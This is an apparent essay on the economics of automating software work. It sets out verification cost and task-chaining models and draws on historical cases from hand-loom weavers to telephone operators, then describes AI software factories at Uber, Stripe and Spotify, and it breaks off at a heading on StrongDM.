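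Machine learning has made automation less dependent on written rules, because developers can now train a model on examples, or reward it for results that pass a check, without knowing the rules. A coding agent can often repair a defect even though nobody could have listed the steps in advance. But somebody still has to describe the result they want and check whether the agent produced it. A task without known rules may therefore be easy to automate if its results are easy to check, and even a task with clear steps may be hard to automate if nobody can tell whether the outcome is right.

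Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, built a more general version of the task model. A firm assigns each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. If a worker earns *w* an hour and completes *l* units, each unit costs *w/l*. If a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *k* units, the firm automates the task when *r/k* is less than *w/l*. Automation displaces labour by adding to the tasks that machines can do, but people can gain work when new tasks appear in which they have the advantage. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2026), in *Tasks at work*, distinguish automation from technology that makes workers more productive at tasks they keep.

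Dividing work into narrower steps should reduce the range of problems that come up in each step, so a less versatile machine can cope with it. *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) models a firm that chooses how to divide tasks into steps, how fast each step must go and whether a person or a machine does it. In the model, unexpected problems come up during the work, and people and machines differ in how wide a range of problems they can solve and how well they tolerate a faster pace. The standard model takes the list of tasks as given, so it can't be used to explain why a factory and a craft shop might automate different things.

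### What a factory supplies

A software factory has to write specifications, because the person who decides what to build is not the one who codes it. A journeyman in a craft shop can keep this information in their head. An agent can use the specifications a company wrote for its programmers, but not ones that exist only in conversation. In *Designing Software for Software Factories*, Shrivu, an engineer who builds an AI software factory for his employer, describes written "contracts" he keeps beside the code. A good one explains how the project is likely to develop, how to validate a change and which kinds of change are risky.

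Standard hand-offs let a company automate one stage without redesigning the others. If every programmer submits work as a pull request, an agent can submit one too, and reviewers can follow the same process.

Somebody has to set up the automation, so volume matters. Babbage thought the division of labour needed large capital and great demand for the product, and the same applies to the tools that follow from it. Shrivu requires a software factory to handle many requests at once, which excludes a system where they all have to wait for a single test environment.

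Managers can use a factory's records to see where automation would save the most. Babbage estimated that cutting a quarter of the time spent on fixing pinheads would reduce the cost of pins by about 13 per cent, whereas halving the time spent on coiling wire would make almost no difference. (His wage table suggests a saving nearer 10 per cent, since the women who fixed the heads earned so little.) Records also help people improve the automation. Shrivu stores what the agents did along with the reviewers' comments, and about once a week an agent uses these records to propose changes to the contracts and the code.

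The last ingredient is automatic checks, which let an agent find its own mistakes and try again. Shrivu compares a set of tests to the reward in machine learning, because the tests give each solution a score that the agent can try to raise. His checks range from catching simple errors in the code to having an agent click through the finished product. He warns against requiring a person to start any of them, since the agent then has to wait.

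A company can also build a factory too early. Shrivu says that treating new projects this way led to bloated code that people found harder to understand. He advises having a person and an agent write the first 3,000 to 10,000 lines together, so that later work has patterns to follow. This is one engineer's experience and he gives no comparison figures, but it matches Munson's finding at SDC that tools were of little use until people had settled on a way of working.

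### A rule for handing over a task

A simple calculation shows how these factors affect automation. Suppose a person needs *h* hours for a task, and a coding agent succeeds at it with probability *p*. Running the agent costs the equivalent of *a* hours, and checking its result takes *c* hours (the verification cost). If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand.

Without the agent, the task costs *h* hours. With it, the average cost is *a + c + (1 − p) × h*. The saving is the difference, *p × h − a − c*, so the company should hand over the task when

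***p × h > a + c***

If an agent succeeds nine times in ten at a 2-hour task, it saves an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 hours of work. If running the agent takes a quarter of an hour and checking its output takes half an hour, the net saving is 1.8 − 0.75 = 1.05 hours. If checking took the full 2 hours, handing over the task would never save time, even with a perfect agent.

A written specification raises *p*, and it also lowers *a* if the company needed to write it anyway. Automatic tests lower *c*. A higher volume of work spreads the setup time over more tasks. If setup takes 40 hours and each task saves 1.05 hours, the company needs 39 such tasks to save time overall. A factory may handle that many in a week, while a craft shop may never do so.

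The rule has no term for creativity. Creative work may be harder for an agent to do, which lowers *p*, or harder to judge, which raises *c*. But a dull task can also have a high verification cost, so a company may be better off leaving it to a person.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. Suppose instead that it misses one failure in five, and that each missed failure takes 50 hours to fix later. In the 2-hour example, the agent fails one time in ten, so 2 per cent of tasks end in a missed failure. Each takes 48 hours more to fix than redoing the task straight away would have taken. This adds 0.96 hours to the average time per task, which removes almost all of the saving.

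### One check or three

Suppose a programmer has three adjacent tasks: updating a library, adapting the code that uses it and changing the build settings. They take 2, 3 and 2 hours by hand, or 7 hours in total. The agent succeeds at each with probability 0.9, running it takes none of the programmer's time, and each check of its work takes an hour.

If the programmer checks after every task, the saving is 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3 hours. With a single check at the end, the agent has to get all three tasks right, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If any failure means redoing all 7 hours, the saving is 0.729 × 7 − 1 = 4.1 hours. Checking once saves more time, even though the programmer has to redo everything more than a quarter of the time.

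| Length of each check | Saving with three checks | Saving with one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 0.6 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 0.2 hours | 5.7 hours | 4.9 hours |

When checks take little time, the order reverses, because catching a mistake early saves more time than looking for it takes. A factory therefore has reason to keep its stages separate if it has good automatic tests, and to merge them if people have to do the checking. The single check also saves more time if good records show which task failed and the programmer has to redo only that one. A one-hour check then saves 0.9 × 7 − 1 = 5.3 hours.

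If the times are changed to 3, 3 and 1 hours, the one-hour task is worth handing over only as part of a chain. By itself it is not, since 0.9 × 1 is less than the hour needed to check it. But giving the agent all three tasks with one final check saves 4.1 hours, while giving it only the two longer tasks as a chain saves 0.81 × 6 − 1 = 3.9.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build a formal model around this effect in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They use the term "AI chain" for an unbroken run of tasks that AI performs before a person checks the last result. In one of their examples, three tasks take 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand. AI is very reliable at the first and last but succeeds at the middle one only 30 per cent of the time. If the firm considers each task separately, it gives AI only the last one, and the work takes 35.4 units in total. Giving AI all three takes 15.6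 units, because nobody has to do the long first task by hand and one short check covers all three.

The order of tasks matters for the same reason. In another example, AI is fairly good at two of four tasks and poor at the other two. If the two kinds of task alternate, the firm uses no AI. If the two tasks AI is fairly good at are next to each other, AI does both. The four tasks are the same in each case, so counting how many AI can do would not reveal the difference.

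Demirer and colleagues assume that after a failure the worker runs AI again until it succeeds, instead of doing the work by hand. For one task this gives the same break-even point as the rule above, but it changes the result in the example with three tasks. Three separate checks of *c* hours each now take 3*c*/0.9, or 3.3*c*, hours on average. A single final check takes *c*/0.729, or 1.4*c*, hours, so checking once is better however short the checks are. This holds if the agent's success rate on each task is above about 58 per cent. Which assumption is more realistic depends on why agents fail. Retrying works well if failures are random, but an agent that fails because the specification left something out will probably fail again.

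Their evidence fits the model but is not strong. They took about 18,000 tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and compared them with records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. They used a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. The tasks that people gave to AI came in longer runs than chance would produce, but the average run was only 1.45 tasks. After adjustments for the type of occupation or activity, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one next to it.

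Demirer and colleagues also looked at 525 groups of business processes for which practitioners had recorded the order of work. AI did less in these processes when the tasks suited to it were more scattered, but they could not detect this pattern in the occupational data. All of these results are correlations, and because the usage records come from chatbot conversations, the results are weak evidence about agents that work alone for hours.

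A software factory could eliminate some checking work without automating it by having one agent handle a chain of several stages. In a traditional factory, people write documents at each hand-off and inspect what arrives at the next stage. If one agent covers those stages, the company may drop the documents and inspections between them, much as the pin machine made coiling wire unnecessary. The company would still do the final check and would rely on it more.

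### Hand-offs and craft work

Dividing work is worthwhile only if it saves more effort than it takes to hand the work over, since the person who receives it needs to know what the last person did and why. Demirer and colleagues point out that handing work over is easy at "natural seams", such as a finished design or a signed-off specification, and hard in the middle of a task.

They combine this with a version of Babbage's principle, in which a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires. The cost of a job is therefore its total skill multiplied by its total time. In their example, three tasks require 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Passing on the result of task 1 takes another 3 units of time, and passing on the result of task 2 takes half a unit.

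| Who does the work | Cost if hand-offs are free | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, one task each | 9 | 18.5 |
| One person does tasks 1 and 2, another does task 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One person does task 1, another does tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One person does everything | 30 | 30 |

If hand-offs are free, the firm should divide the work completely. If they have a cost, it should keep tasks 1 and 2 together, because explaining task 1 takes three times as long as doing it. The craft arrangement, in which one person does everything, looks expensive in both columns. But the example treats skills as separate when it adds them up, though Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they overlap in practice. Someone who can write a piece of code already knows much of what is needed to test it, so the table probably exaggerates the cost of craft in software.

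Handing work to an agent is a hand-off too. Suppose a three-hour coding task comes with a factory specification. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9, running it costs 0.1 hours and checking takes half an hour, so the saving is 2.1 hours. Now suppose a journeyman has the same task after a long talk with the shop's telephone staff. Writing down what matters from that conversation takes 1.5 hours, and because some of it gets lost, the agent succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. The saving falls to 0.7 × 3 − 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 hours, and the journeyman may as well do the work. (These numbers are invented, but they show how the same coding task can be worth automating in one organisation and not in another.)

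This protection would weaken if AI made it easier to pass on context. An agent that had listened to the conversation would need less explanation and might take on the whole bundle. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that AI can cause firms to redraw jobs by reducing the context lost at hand-offs, even if it automates nothing. In one case of the model, bundling protects the most expert job while the firm eliminates a less expert job that used to include the automated task, which suggests that a craft shop's apprentice would be more exposed than its master.

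It is still unclear whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. If checking a task takes less skill than doing it, one worker can cover more tasks, but simpler hand-offs also make it easier to divide tasks among workers. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which will happen. In *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) told his students that "we know almost nothing about this so far", referring to how organisational design affects the adoption of AI.

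### The tasks left over

The main counter-argument is that automating part of a process makes the rest more valuable. If an agent writes code ten times faster but people review it at the old pace, reviewing limits how much the company can release, and good reviewers become more important.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) express this argument mathematically in *O-Ring Automation*, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, the qualities of the individual tasks are multiplied together, so one bad result can ruin the whole product. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

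Suppose a programmer divides the day equally between three tasks and achieves a quality of 1 in each. Output is the product of the three qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A machine then takes over one task with a quality of 0.8. The programmer has 50 per cent more time for each of the other two, and in this model their quality rises in proportion. Output rises to 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.8, even though the machine does its task worse than the programmer did.

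Automating one task also changes the value of automating the next. Suppose the machine achieves a quality of 2, a unit of output is worth 1, and automating each task costs 5. Automating one task raises output to 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5, which does not cover the cost. Automating two raises it to 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, which more than covers the cost of 10. A company might therefore automate nothing for years and then automate several tasks at once, even if the technology improves steadily.

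Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of "exposure" to AI, which count how many of a job's tasks AI can do, will overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. The size of the effect depends on the assumption that work improves in proportion to the time spent on it, which seems doubtful for much of software. Spending three times as long deciding whether to release a program will not usually make the decision three times as good.

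A more valuable task does not guarantee more jobs either. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each could make ten, and customers bought no more calculators than before, the firm would need only one worker. Employment grows only if lower prices attract enough new demand. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, makes the same point about lawyers. The part of their work that AI can't do might expand to fill the day, or there might be fewer lawyers.

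Displaced workers can also crowd into the tasks that remain. In *GATE* (2025), a growth model of the whole economy, tasks that machines cannot do hold back growth, but less so if people move into them quickly. By the same reasoning, if thousands of coders retrained as reviewers, reviewing would hold up fewer projects and reviewers would have less power to negotiate higher pay.

The effect on workers also depends on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) begins with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who did similar routine work 40 years ago but have since fared differently. If automation removes the simpler tasks from an occupation, fewer people are qualified for what is left, so wages can rise while employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so wages can fall while employment rises. Automating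 a tester's checklist would remove the simpler tasks, provided the tester's role includes other work.

Imas argues that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk, both because automating one task can eliminate the whole job and because the employer has more reason to pay for the automation. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. The company can save the workers' entire wages if that is their only remaining task, but it still needs them if they have 19 others. The gain from automating a test checklist is therefore larger where a separate department only runs checklists.

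A craft worker with 20 tasks is safer by this reasoning, but perhaps not permanently. A reader who commented on Imas's essay pointed out that such a job could end abruptly. Each task that AI takes over leaves the worker with fewer tasks, and may make the remaining ones more valuable. When only one is left, the company has the same reason to automate it as it had to automate the checklist.

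## Whom did earlier industrial automation displace first?

Many of the first people to lose work to machines were well-paid craft workers, although the people with the narrowest jobs should have been first if dividing work prepares it for machines. Telephone operators and typists did roughly fit that pattern. Much depended on how employers had organised the work before the machines arrived.

### Spinners, weavers and croppers

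By the eighteenth century, English merchants had split textile production into stages. Women spun yarn in their cottages, weavers made it into cloth, and in the woollen trade other workers finished the cloth's surface. Each stage was still a whole trade, whereas workers in Babbage's pin factory each repeated a single movement.

Machines took over spinning first, from the 1770s. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that a shortage of spinners had pushed up their wages, which made machines worth developing. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, dispute this. They collected records of spinners' pay and found that it was low and had not risen much before the machines appeared.

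Allen's argument is stronger for weaving, where two separate ways of estimating earnings agree. Cheap machine-spun yarn greatly increased demand for hand-loom weavers. Their number peaked at close to 250,000 around 1810–20, and for about two decades from the late 1790s they earned more than building labourers. These high earnings made it worthwhile to replace the weavers with machines. Edmund Cartwright had already spent about £30,000 on power looms without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful design in 1803.

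Allowing for stoppages, his loom passed the shuttle across the cloth only 35 times a minute, compared with about 65 for a good hand-loom weaver. But a factory could run the loom for 12 to 14 hours a day, while the weaver worked about 9.5. A new machine for preparing the yarn also allowed one woman, with an assistant, to tend two looms. Two looms made about 55,000 passes in a 13-hour day, while the weaver made about 37,000 in 9.5 hours, and the women earned less than the weaver. By 1860, new designs reached 200 passes a minute.

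Weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, and their numbers fell soon afterwards. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out that the power-loom workers who replaced them were fewer, earned less and worked in dangerous conditions.

The croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, were also skilled and well paid. According to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then, 1,170 of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work, which left fewer than a quarter fully employed. Croppers were prominent among the Yorkshire Luddites, who attacked the new machines in 1812.

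### Why weaving jobs grew and then disappeared

The economist James Bessen reports in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that machines eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. Yet the United States had about four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) explains this with the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If a worker produces *A* yards an hour and customers buy *D* yards, the industry needs *D/A* hours of labour. In Bessen's simple model of a competitive industry, doubling *A* halves both the labour cost and the price of a yard. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 2.8 times as much cloth and employment rises by about 40 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and employment falls by about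 30 per cent.

Bessen thinks demand was elastic at first because most people could afford very little cloth. They would pay a lot for a first set of clothes, but would buy curtains only once cloth was cheap. Across the American cotton industry, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century and consumption rose a hundredfold, which implies that employment roughly tripled if we ignore trade. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only a little. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of the later losses.

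Factory weaving also required skill. Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, finds that much of the growth in output per hour came from better workers, who needed less time to monitor each loom. The power loom devalued the handloom weavers' skill and created a new one, which mostly other people acquired.

### American factories in the 1890s

In 1894 the US Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor to investigate how machinery affected workers. His agents compared hand and factory methods of making several hundred precisely defined products, one operation at a time. For about three-quarters of the hand methods, they had to find employers or workmen who remembered how people used to do the job. The results, published in 1899 as the *Hand and Machine Labor* study, were so complicated that economists made little use of them for over a century. Atack, Margo and Rhode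 (2019) digitised and analysed them in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*.

In one comparison, a shoemaker making 100 pairs of men's laced shoes performed 72 tasks by hand, including carving a wooden model of each customer's feet. The factory divided the work into 173 tasks, 80 of which used steam power, and bought standard wooden models from a supplier. Across all the products compared, factories needed about a seventh of the labour time that hand production did.

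*De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) also reports that work was divided more finely as it was mechanised. The average worker carried out 49 per cent of a product's operations under hand methods but only 9 per cent in a factory. In the operations common to both, skilled workers' share of working time fell from 44 to 13 per cent.

Steam explains only a small part of the deskilling. About 45 per cent of these factory operations used no powered machinery, and even there the skilled share fell from 43 to 18 per cent. Atack and colleagues estimate that powered machinery accounted for 16 per cent of the deskilling, or 8 per cent once they allow for scale, the division of labour and other differences. The division of labour accounted for about 46 per cent, but that figure is a correlation. Only the machinery estimate has a good claim to be causal, because it relies on whether engineers of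 the time knew how to mechanise an action, such as cutting or stitching, which a factory owner could not influence.

On speed, *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) similarly attributes only a quarter to a third of the factories' productivity advantage directly to powered machinery.

Because the study compares old methods with new ones, it cannot show whether a particular firm divided the work before it bought machines. But American manufacturers had been dividing labour more finely well before steam power became widespread in the decades after the Civil War. The agents also sought out the most advanced factories, so the figures probably overstate how much skill the average factory had eliminated.

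Only 4 per cent of the hand tasks had no factory equivalent, whereas a third of the factory tasks were new. About 20 per cent of the new tasks involved supervising work or inspecting, finishing and packing the product, and another 15 per cent were done by the people who ran the steam engines. These are the closest equivalents in the study to QA and infrastructure work. Inspection became necessary because no single worker was responsible for a whole pair of shoes any more.

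Manufacturing employment grew enormously over the century, but skilled manual workers' share of it fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910. Blacksmiths, who had once made goods ranging from pans to ploughs, turned to repairs or went out of business.

### From the factory to the continuous-process plant

Later machinery often had the opposite effect on skill. *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (Goldin and Katz, 1998) distinguishes the move from artisan shops to factories from the later move to continuous-process plants, such as oil refineries, where material flows through the equipment with little handling. The first change replaced craftsmen with machines and less skilled operatives. The second removed many of the workers who carried materials and fed machines, but plants still needed skilled workers to install the equipment and keep it running. In American data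 from 1909 to 1940, industries that used more capital and electricity per worker tended to employ better-educated production workers.

So whether automation removes skilled or unskilled work first depends on how a firm organizes work before it automates. A craft shop has few unskilled workers to replace, while a factory has already shifted much of its skilled work to operatives.

### Who programs the machine tool?

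Machinists shape metal parts on lathes and milling machines. By the 1950s, large engineering firms had moved some of the planning into offices and given repetitive jobs to semi-skilled operators, but machinists still decided how to cut many of the harder parts. A numerically controlled machine tool instead follows coded instructions for how to cut the part, originally stored on punched tape. Engineers at MIT demonstrated one in 1952, with funding from the US Air Force.

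David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers had an alternative to numerical control. In a system called record-playback, which General Electric had built in the 1940s, a machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the movements for the machine to repeat. Noble thought that managers and the military preferred numerical control partly because it gave the planning to office programmers and so reduced the machinists' power. This worked less well in practice, because firms still needed experienced people on the shop floor to correct faulty tapes and deal with worn tools.

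The main objection to Noble's account is that record-playback could repeat only what a machinist could do, and the Air Force wanted curved aircraft parts that were extremely difficult to cut by hand. This explains why the Air Force paid for numerical control, but not why an ordinary workshop would want the programming done in an office. Maryellen Kelley's survey of American plants, published in 1990, suggests that many did not. Machinists often wrote programs themselves, especially in small plants with simple organisations.

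Noble may therefore be right about some managers' motives but overstate their success. Plants could use the machine with either arrangement, and their size and habits influenced which one they used. Numerical control also spread slowly, reaching only a few per cent of American machine tools by the early 1980s.

The people who eventually lost jobs were mostly less educated. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, studied the computerised tools that replaced punched tape from the 1970s. Total employment rose in the industries most exposed to these tools because gains for college-educated workers outweighed losses among the less educated.

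### Telephone operators

Operators at a manual telephone exchange connected calls by plugging wires into a board. The work was already highly specialised, but companies still looked for high-school graduates with good eyesight, quick arithmetic and a calm temperament. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) classes it as middle-skill work. Nearly all the operators were young women. Operators made up about half the workforce of AT&T, which by the early 1920s was the largest employer in the United States.

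The automatic exchange, invented in 1889, let callers connect themselves by turning a dial. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, managers at the AT&T-controlled Bell companies disliked the idea of giving customers this work and valued the flexibility of human operators. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and did not replace its last manual exchange until 1978.

Call switching was a narrow task, but almost everything else in the business depended on it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T had built its equipment, prices, accounting and billing around the operators and had to adapt them before it could automate. Automation was most valuable in large cities, because each new subscriber had to be able to reach all the others and the work became more complicated as an exchange grew. Small exchanges gained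 little from the machinery and did not get it for decades.

The change was abrupt for the operators in any one city. After two or three years of preparation, engineers switched an exchange over in a few minutes. The number of young women working as operators in that city then fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The operators who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which required more experience.

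Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual telephone operators through the census and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators over 25 did worst. Ten years later, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than the comparison women. Operators who found other work tended to be in lower-paid occupations. Women who reached working age after automation fared better. More of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants, and their overall employment rate did not fall. The limited wage data show no significant fall in local pay either. This recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

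### Offices after 1980

Large offices had divided clerical work into typing, filing and bookkeeping long before cheap computers arrived, so typists in a central pool, like telephone operators, did one kind of work. When word processors became common, managers began to type their own letters, and typing dwindled as a separate job. Secretaries also arranged meetings and dealt with visitors, so they had more tasks left.

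Over the following decades, clerical work's share of American employment fell, while professional jobs and low-paid service jobs grew. Pay did not always fall with employment. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks, who became fewer but better paid, with inventory clerks, who became more numerous but worse paid. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), Autor reports that the number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, although cash machines had taken over much of their routine work. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so banks opened more branches. Teller employment has since fallen.

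*Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) shows how managers influenced the way jobs changed when one large American bank began to process pictures of cheques instead of the paper. Downstairs, in the deposits department, software replaced high-school-educated clerks who had typed in the amounts, and the remaining jobs became narrower. Upstairs, clerks dealt with exceptions such as overdrafts and stopped cheques. Managers there used the same technology to combine tasks, so that one clerk could deal with all the problems on an account. Those jobs became broader and required more problem-solving.

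### The cases compared

| Case | Was the work already subdivided? | Whose work went first? | How long did it take? | What happened to employment and pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English spinning | Into stages, each a whole trade | Women who spun at home, probably for low pay | A few decades from the 1770s | Cottage spinning disappeared, but demand for weavers soared |
| Cloth cropping | Into stages, each a whole trade | Skilled, well-paid men | About ten years in Yorkshire | Fewer than a quarter of croppers had full-time work by 1817 |
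| Hand-loom weaving | Into stages, each a whole trade | Skilled weavers, after a period of high pay | About 20 years from the first successful loom to the fall in wages | Pay collapsed before employment; American factory weaving jobs multiplied, then nearly vanished in the twentieth century |
| US manufacturing | Partly, and much more so in factories | Skilled artisans | Much of the nineteenth century | Total employment grew, but the skilled share fell |
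| Machine tools | Partly | Machinists lost planning tasks; less-educated workers later lost jobs | Several decades from 1952 | Total employment rose in the most exposed industries |
| Telephone exchanges | Yes | Middle-skill young women | 59 years across AT&T, but minutes at each exchange | Older operators lost work or pay; later generations found other jobs |
| Offices | Yes in typing pools, less so for secretaries | Typists and routine clerks | Several decades from about 1980 | Clerical work's share of employment fell, with mixed effects on pay |

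Machines usually took over work that employers had separated from other tasks and needed in large quantities. High wages or a shortage of workers often gave employers a further reason to mechanise. The least skilled workers were seldom displaced first. In the 1890s study, for instance, common labourers accounted for only 6 per cent of the time in hand production, so replacing them would have saved little.

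### How well does the comparison fit software?

The weavers' history suggests that checking code may not remain valuable just because coding has become cheap. Machine spinning made weavers scarce and raised their pay, which encouraged inventors to automate weaving too. The same could happen to testers and reviewers, since high spending on checking would give companies more reason to automate it. Reviewers' work may not stay in demand for even the roughly 20 years that weavers prospered.

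Software firms can adopt new machines faster than mill owners could. Every power loom required metal, factory space and a share of a steam engine. Once a coding agent can do a task, a company can run more copies of it for little more than the price of the computing. AT&T's experience suggests that some delays will remain, since its main early obstacle was that the rest of the business depended on operators. A bank that requires a named person to approve each software release would likewise have to change its rules, and perhaps persuade its regulator, before an agent could take over. But those changes take months or years, while AT&T needed decades to convert small exchanges. If most companies make them at about the same time, displaced programmers will have fewer jobs to move to than telephone operators did in cities with plenty of office work.

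Demand for software is harder to compare with demand for cloth. Programming employment grew after compilers took over most of what was then called coding, as cotton employment did after the power loom, so demand for software has been elastic. Nobody has a reliable way to tell how close it is to the point that demand for cloth reached in the twentieth century. Companies still have many processes they would like to automate and old programs to replace, but they can absorb only so much new software, because somebody has to decide what it should do and staff have to learn to use it.

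Bessen's formula also must be adjusted for software, because an extra copy of a program takes no programming, whereas an extra yard of cloth always takes some weaving. If a lower price brings an accounting package ten times as many customers, its maker may need more servers and support staff, but not ten times as many developers. For programming jobs, *D* has to be a count of new programs and changes to old ones. Custom software is closer to cloth, since each customer needs separate work. The maker of packaged software may also have few competitors, in which case it can keep the savings as profit instead of cutting the price, and demand will not grow.

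The 1890s factories offer the most hopeful precedent for testers, because mechanisation created many inspection and supervision tasks. People did this work partly because the machines could not. One exception was the Northrop loom, which American mills began to buy in the 1890s. It stopped by itself when a warp thread broke, so one weaver could watch many more looms. A simple mechanical device can detect a broken thread, but coding agents can run tests, read error messages and review one another's changes, so they can do much more of the inspection that earlier machines left to people. A software company that automates coding may therefore create fewer checking jobs than the shoe factory did, even if it has far more to check.

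## How does an AI software factory work?

An AI software factory sends work through many of the same stages as the factories of the 1970s, but coding agents do most of the work and people step in at a few chosen points. A coding agent stops after one session, so a factory has to connect many sessions. To do this, according to *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026), a company needs software that schedules the sessions, stops them from competing for the same resources, passes information from one to the next and limits how often an agent can retry. It also needs checks that the agent cannot interfere with, and rules for when to call in a person.

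### From request to release

*Agentic SDLC at Uber* (AI Engineer, 2026), a written version of a talk by Uber engineers, explains the company's software factory through one small feature. (SDLC stands for software development life cycle.) The feature would suggest a better pickup point to riders leaving a crowded World Cup stadium. The engineers presented it as an example of how the factory's parts fit together, not as something Uber had already launched.

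The request begins as a discussion in Slack, a workplace chat program. Someone tags Cortana, Uber's internal AI assistant, which researches past events at large venues and helps turn the idea into a specification. The specification contains a proposal to launch in North America, two versions of the screen, a plan for an experiment to compare them and a list of existing code the team can reuse.

Uber's coding agent, Minion, takes over from there. It works in an environment that already contains all the company's code, so it can change the phone app and its servers together. Stripe, a payments company, also calls its agents minions. Stripe's *Minions* describes how an engineer starts one from a Slack thread and has no further contact with it until a pull request is ready for review. Each minion gets its own machine within about 10 seconds, with no access to real customer data. Some of its steps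 are ordinary code that runs the same way every time. In others, such as implementing the task or repairing a failed test, the agent decides what to do.

The automatic checks that take the least time and computing power run first. At Stripe, a program looks for common mistakes in under five seconds, and CI then runs the relevant tests from over three million. If any fail, the minion gets one more attempt. After a second round of CI, the work goes back to the engineer, because Stripe thinks further rounds aren't worth running. Before CI begins, Uber's agent starts the app in a simulator, compares a screenshot with the design and tests the connection to the server. This catches mistakes early and saves scarce CI capacity.

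The approval stage at Uber starts with a review of the change by a small AI model, and a more powerful one reviews it later. The human reviewer then receives a table of the checks, with screenshots. At Stripe, the engineer who started the minion looks at the result and asks a colleague to review it.

A change that works in a test environment still has to be released to customers. Once the feature is running, monitoring produces new requests. Medisetty (2026) says in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* that agents at Uber sort through alerts and debug incoming bug reports, and people review their work. When the stadium experiment ends, another agent can remove the losing version of the screen. Uber can schedule such jobs for Sunday, when CI is less busy, and limit how many of the resulting pull requests engineers find on Monday morning.

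These factories already handle a lot of work. In early 2026 Stripe was merging over 1,300 pull requests a week that contained no human-written code. Uber attributes more than 70 per cent of its pull requests to agents, although an agent may have written only part of the code in some of them. With the model held constant, Uber also cut the cost of an agent session by 52 per cent between its peak in June 2026 and August. In the rule for handing over a task, this lowers *a*, the cost of running the agent, but not *c*, the cost of having a person check the result.

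### Shapiro's levels and the dark factory

Companies differ in how much they leave to agents. Dan Shapiro proposed a scale for this in *The Five Levels* (January 2026), after seeing dozens of companies try to use AI for programming. He modelled its six levels, numbered zero to five, on the American government's levels of driving automation.

| Level | Name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code and accepts or rejects suggestions |
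| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over small, routine pieces and reviews all of them |
| 2 | Junior developer | Writes code together with the AI and still reads every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code, most of which the AI has written |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, which agents carry out |
| 5 | Dark factory | Supplies specifications and never reads the code |

The top level is called the dark factory, after manufacturing plants where robots work with the lights off because they don't need to see. In a dark factory for software, no person writes or reads the code before release.

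A company can be at several levels at once. Stripe's minions work unattended, as at level 4, but engineers still review their code, as at level 3. The scale also combines how much code AI writes with how much of it people check, and these can change separately. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, the vast majority with no person involved. The system behind them has been running for several years and worked well for simple changes before Spotify introduced its coding agent, Honk. Spotify was therefore merging some code that nobody had read while it was still far from the top of Shapiro's scale. This was presumably possible because the changes were repetitive and easy to check automatically.

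### StrongDM's factory

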